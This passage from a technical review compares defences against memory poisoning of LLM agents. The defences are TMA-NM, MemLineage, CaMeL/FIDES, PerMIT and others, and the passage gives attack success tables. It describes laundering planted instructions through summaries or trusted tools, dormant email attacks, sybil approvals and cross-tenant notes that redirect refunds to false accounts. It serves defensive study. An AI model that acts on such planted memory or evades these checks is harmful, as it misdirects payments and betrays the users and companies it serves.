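| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundering attacks that succeeded | Legitimate but unconfirmed actions allowed automatically |
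|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 68 | 100 |
| Scoring the content | 0 | 68 | 100 |
| Derivation records, as in MemLineage | 0 | 47 | 0 |
| Labels within one session, as in CaMeL and FIDES | 84 | 68 | 100 |
| TMA-NM | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every defence allowed all the legitimate actions that trusted sources had confirmed, so TMA-NM didn't reach zero by refusing everything. None of the 192 attack attempts on each channel succeeded against it, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%.

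The competing defenses in this comparison are Louck's own simplified versions. The one based on CaMeL and FIDES treats everything in memory as clean, so its results were bound to be identical to the undefended agent's. This fairly reflects what CaMeL and FIDES leave out, but it doesn't test what would happen if a memory store saved their labels with each note.

Louck assumes that laundering a memory through a summary or a tool removes its link to the untrusted source, and that MemLineage then trusts the item by default. MemLineage does have that default, but in their main tests Ouyang and Hou counted everything in the context as a parent, so an ordinary summary would keep its link. The 47% figure therefore applies to a system that loses links, and may not apply to MemLineage in its most cautious setting.

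Louck also tried a stricter version that refuses an action when the derivation record is inconclusive. On three models, this reduced the success rate of attacks through summaries from 78% to zero, but 74% of attacks through a trusted tool still worked. It also blocked every legitimate action with an inconclusive source. Marking a tool's output as untrusted whenever its input was untrusted closes the trusted-tool route, and a derivation system could adopt the same rule.

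TMA-NM's result of zero also needs careful interpretation, because the benchmark supplied correct origin labels and a fixed rule made the decision. The language model affected only whether the agent attempted the harmful action. The result is good evidence that the rule stops the attacks when the labels are right, but it provides little evidence of how often a deployed monitor would assign the correct labels.

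Louck also ran the monitor with Mem0, a memory product that uses a language model to rewrite what it stores. Attacks succeeded in half of 96 runs without a defence and in none with TMA-NM, because the monitor kept the authority in its own record, outside the rewritten text. In another test, none of 4,032 attack runs succeeded, but the test identified the value behind each action by comparing text. Louck acknowledges that an attacker could evade this method by disguising the value. The monitor may also fail to trace an account number that an agent assembles from several fragments in its context.

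The independence of sources matters as much as their number. When Louck simulated an attacker who controlled one trusted source, no attacks succeeded. When the attacker controlled two separate sources, 67% succeeded, but requiring three sources stopped them all. When the two sources shared an operator, 67% of attacks also succeeded against a simple count of sources, but a check for shared operators stopped them. Louck doesn't measure how often everyday actions have two independent sources. A bank and a supplier register might both confirm an account, but Alder's refund rules may exist in only one place.

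### A gate for each value

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) goes further and stops the main agent from reading untrusted memory at all. A separate reader with no tools reads it instead, as in the dual-LLM pattern. Memory is stored in immutable blocks, each labeled with its source. The main agent works with these blocks through seven operations: write, recall, fill, crystallize, display, confirm and evict.

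Recall returns readable text only if the content is trusted. Otherwise it returns an opaque handle, which the agent can pass along but not read. Fill searches the untrusted part of memory and also returns handles. Crystallize produces a summary in a fixed format. This summary stays untrusted when it goes back into memory, so summarising untrusted content can't make it trusted.

Untrusted content becomes trusted only at a confirmation gate, which shows the exact value, the user's original instruction and the source. A person, a language model or both can decide whether to trust the value. In the payment example, Clara would see Larch's supposed new account number and its source, a ticket. Values that she types herself don't need confirmation.

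Jiang and colleagues prove two properties and have checked the proofs by machine for the single-user case. Action Integrity requires every argument that reaches a sensitive tool to be a value that the user typed or that the same user approved for that tool. Reasoning Integrity applies to two runs with the same user input, starting state and random choices, but different untrusted memories. If the gate displays the same things and receives the same decisions in both runs, the agent must act and reply in the same way. Hidden text can therefore influence the agent only through what the gate shows.

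PerMIT's approvals are broader than TMA-NM's. Each approval covers an exact value at an exact tool. The agent can reuse it, which saves the user from repeated questions, but it isn't tied to a task, a time or the other arguments in the call. Suppose Clara approves an account for a £40 refund and later approves £900 as the amount of a different payment through the same tool. Action Integrity alone wouldn't prevent a £900 payment to the first account, because both values are now approved. TMA-NM would prevent it, because its approvals cover the whole payment.

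The researchers tested the design on Trojan Hippo, the attack that plants a dormant item through one email. The table compares PerMIT, under two kinds of gate, with an undefended agent that searches stored documents. Each cell gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, then an average score out of 100 for seven useful memory abilities.

| Model | No defence | PerMIT, gate accepts everything | PerMIT, model checks each request |
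|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0; 86 | 0; 97 | 0; 93 |
| GLM-5 | 10; 73 | 10; 93 | 0; 88 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 80; 68 | 10; 91 | 0; 91 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20; 99 | 0; 89 | 0; 83 |

For Kimi, most of the protection appeared even when the gate accepted every request, which suggests that much of it came from keeping the text away from the main agent. Claude resisted the attack in every configuration, so its results provide little evidence about the defence. GPT-5.4 lost 16 points of usefulness, while the others gained, partly because PerMIT also changes how the agent searches its memory. Jiang and colleagues haven't tested attackers who keep adjusting their text until it fools the model at the gate.

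### When users share their approvals

PerMIT also lets users rely on each other's decisions. Each approval is a signed record for exact content and an exact tool, and each identity counts once. After *N* fresh approvals, an item becomes "community-confirmed", and later users can use it without checking it again. A qualifying rejection pauses this process and sends the item to a panel. In the tested settings, 20 approvals from a panel of 31 clear the item, and 12 rejections remove it.

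An attacker may control several identities. If *f* of the *N* approvals come from the attacker, and each honest reviewer catches a poisoned item with probability of at least *q*, the chance that all the remaining reviewers miss it is at most

(1 − *q*)^(*N* − *f*).

Suppose ten approvals are needed and each honest reviewer catches half of all poisoned items. The limit is 0.5⁷, or about 0.8%, with three false identities, and rises to 0.5², or 25%, with eight. The full formula adds a second term for items that get through the panel, and raising *N* doesn't reduce that term.

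In the researchers' example settings, the full limit was 0.896% per attempt, and five billion simulated attempts supported the analysis. The risk rises if reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, which is likely when many users rely on the same model. In a live test that required ten approvals, communities of up to 90 agents built shared knowledge about telecom support. None of 12 planted items became community-confirmed, but 12 attempts are too few to show a low failure rate. With 90 agents, the shared knowledge raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's average score on new tasks from 0.65 to 0.80.

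Community approval works better for facts that are true for everyone, such as how to reset a telephone, than for company rules. Ten people at Birch may correctly approve Birch's refund policy, but that doesn't make it Alder's policy. The support firm would need a separate community for each company, or at least a limit on where an approval counts.

### What happens when labels or approvals are wrong

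All four designs trust some component to label sources correctly. Xu and colleagues measured how errors affect their firewall. When 20% of the source records were missing, no attacks succeeded, because the firewall treated unknown sources cautiously, but only 81.4% of legitimate actions went through. False records were more dangerous because this caution did not protect against them. Attacks succeeded 8.8% of the time when 10% of confirmations were forged, and 11.2% of the time when 10% of risky actions were marked as less risky.

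Ordinary user actions can cause text to be mislabelled. If Clara pastes Oscar's ticket into the chat, a monitor that checks only the channel may give Oscar's words Clara's authority, because they came through an authenticated user's chat. PerMIT's rule has the same problem if its software treats pasted text as typed text. The application could mark pasted content separately, but that wouldn't catch a false account number that Clara read in the ticket and retyped.

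The approval channel needs the same protection, because these guarantees fail if an agent can press the approval button or change what the gate displays. A real user can also approve something by mistake. Xu and colleagues exclude attacks that trick a real user into confirming, while in PerMIT the confirmation decision is the main point of risk.

TMA-NM also leaves answers largely unprotected. It blocks only consequential actions, so a poisoned note can still bias what the agent tells a user, although the system can show the note's source. In Cisco's MemoryTrap demonstration, for example, the agent gave insecure advice that would cause harm if a developer followed it. PerMIT covers more of this risk because unconfirmed text can't reach the main agent in readable form.

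### Whose user is trusted?

These trust orders usually place "user" near the top, but on a shared service that category includes Ben. Suppose he tells the assistant, in a Birch session, that refunds above £500 should go through a certain account, and the assistant saves this as a note. The note really came from Ben, and nothing disguises its origin. Clara, who is entitled to both companies' data, later works on Alder's refunds, and a search returns Ben's note. If the system checks only that a user wrote the note, it gives Ben's instruction authority over Alder's refunds.

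The four designs handle this differently.

| Design | What it records about people | What remains open on a shared service |
|---|---|---|
| MemLineage | The writer, with a signature | User input counts as trusted, and the trust rule doesn't ask which user wrote it |
| Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall | The user who confirmed an action | User history has no separate owner field, and the evaluation excludes multi-tenant memory |
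| TMA-NM | An origin and a scope | The action check doesn't use the scope, and memory shared between agents is excluded |
| PerMIT | The user who approved a value for a tool | Community approval can replace the current user's own check |

Louck counts another user's message as untrusted when it arrives as outside content. But that doesn't determine how Clara's agent should treat Ben's note if the note was stored under the origin "user" and the agent retrieves it later. The scope field could determine this if the action check used that field. PerMIT comes closest for a single user, because its theorem requires approval from the user whose agent is acting. But an approval doesn't establish which company's business a note may govern.

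*SAFE-Mem* (October 2026) addresses this more directly by labelling each claim with a kind, an authority and a scope. The kind is what the claim binds, the authority limits which kinds of claim its source may establish, and the scope is whom that authority covers. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) also deals with authorisation across a memory's life.

On the support desk, the action check could combine source and scope. With *S* again as the session's task scope, let scope(*m*) be the tenants for which the author of memory *m* may speak. The memory may justify an action only if

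source(*m*) is trusted and *S* ⊆ scope(*m*).

For Ben's note, scope(*m*) is {Birch}. When Clara works on Alder, *S* is {Alder}, so the note can't justify a payment even though she may read it. If the assistant merges Ben's note with one of Ana's, the safe scope for the result is {Birch} ∩ {Alder}, which is empty. The merged note could still inform Clara, but it would have no authority at either company.

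Scope alone doesn't determine what a person may decide within their company. Ana belongs to Alder, so her notes have the right scope, but she can't abolish Alder's rule that managers approve late refunds. *SAFE-Mem*'s separate labels for kind and authority could express this difference. Her note could set the layout she prefers for her reports, while a change to the refund rule would have to come from an authorized source.
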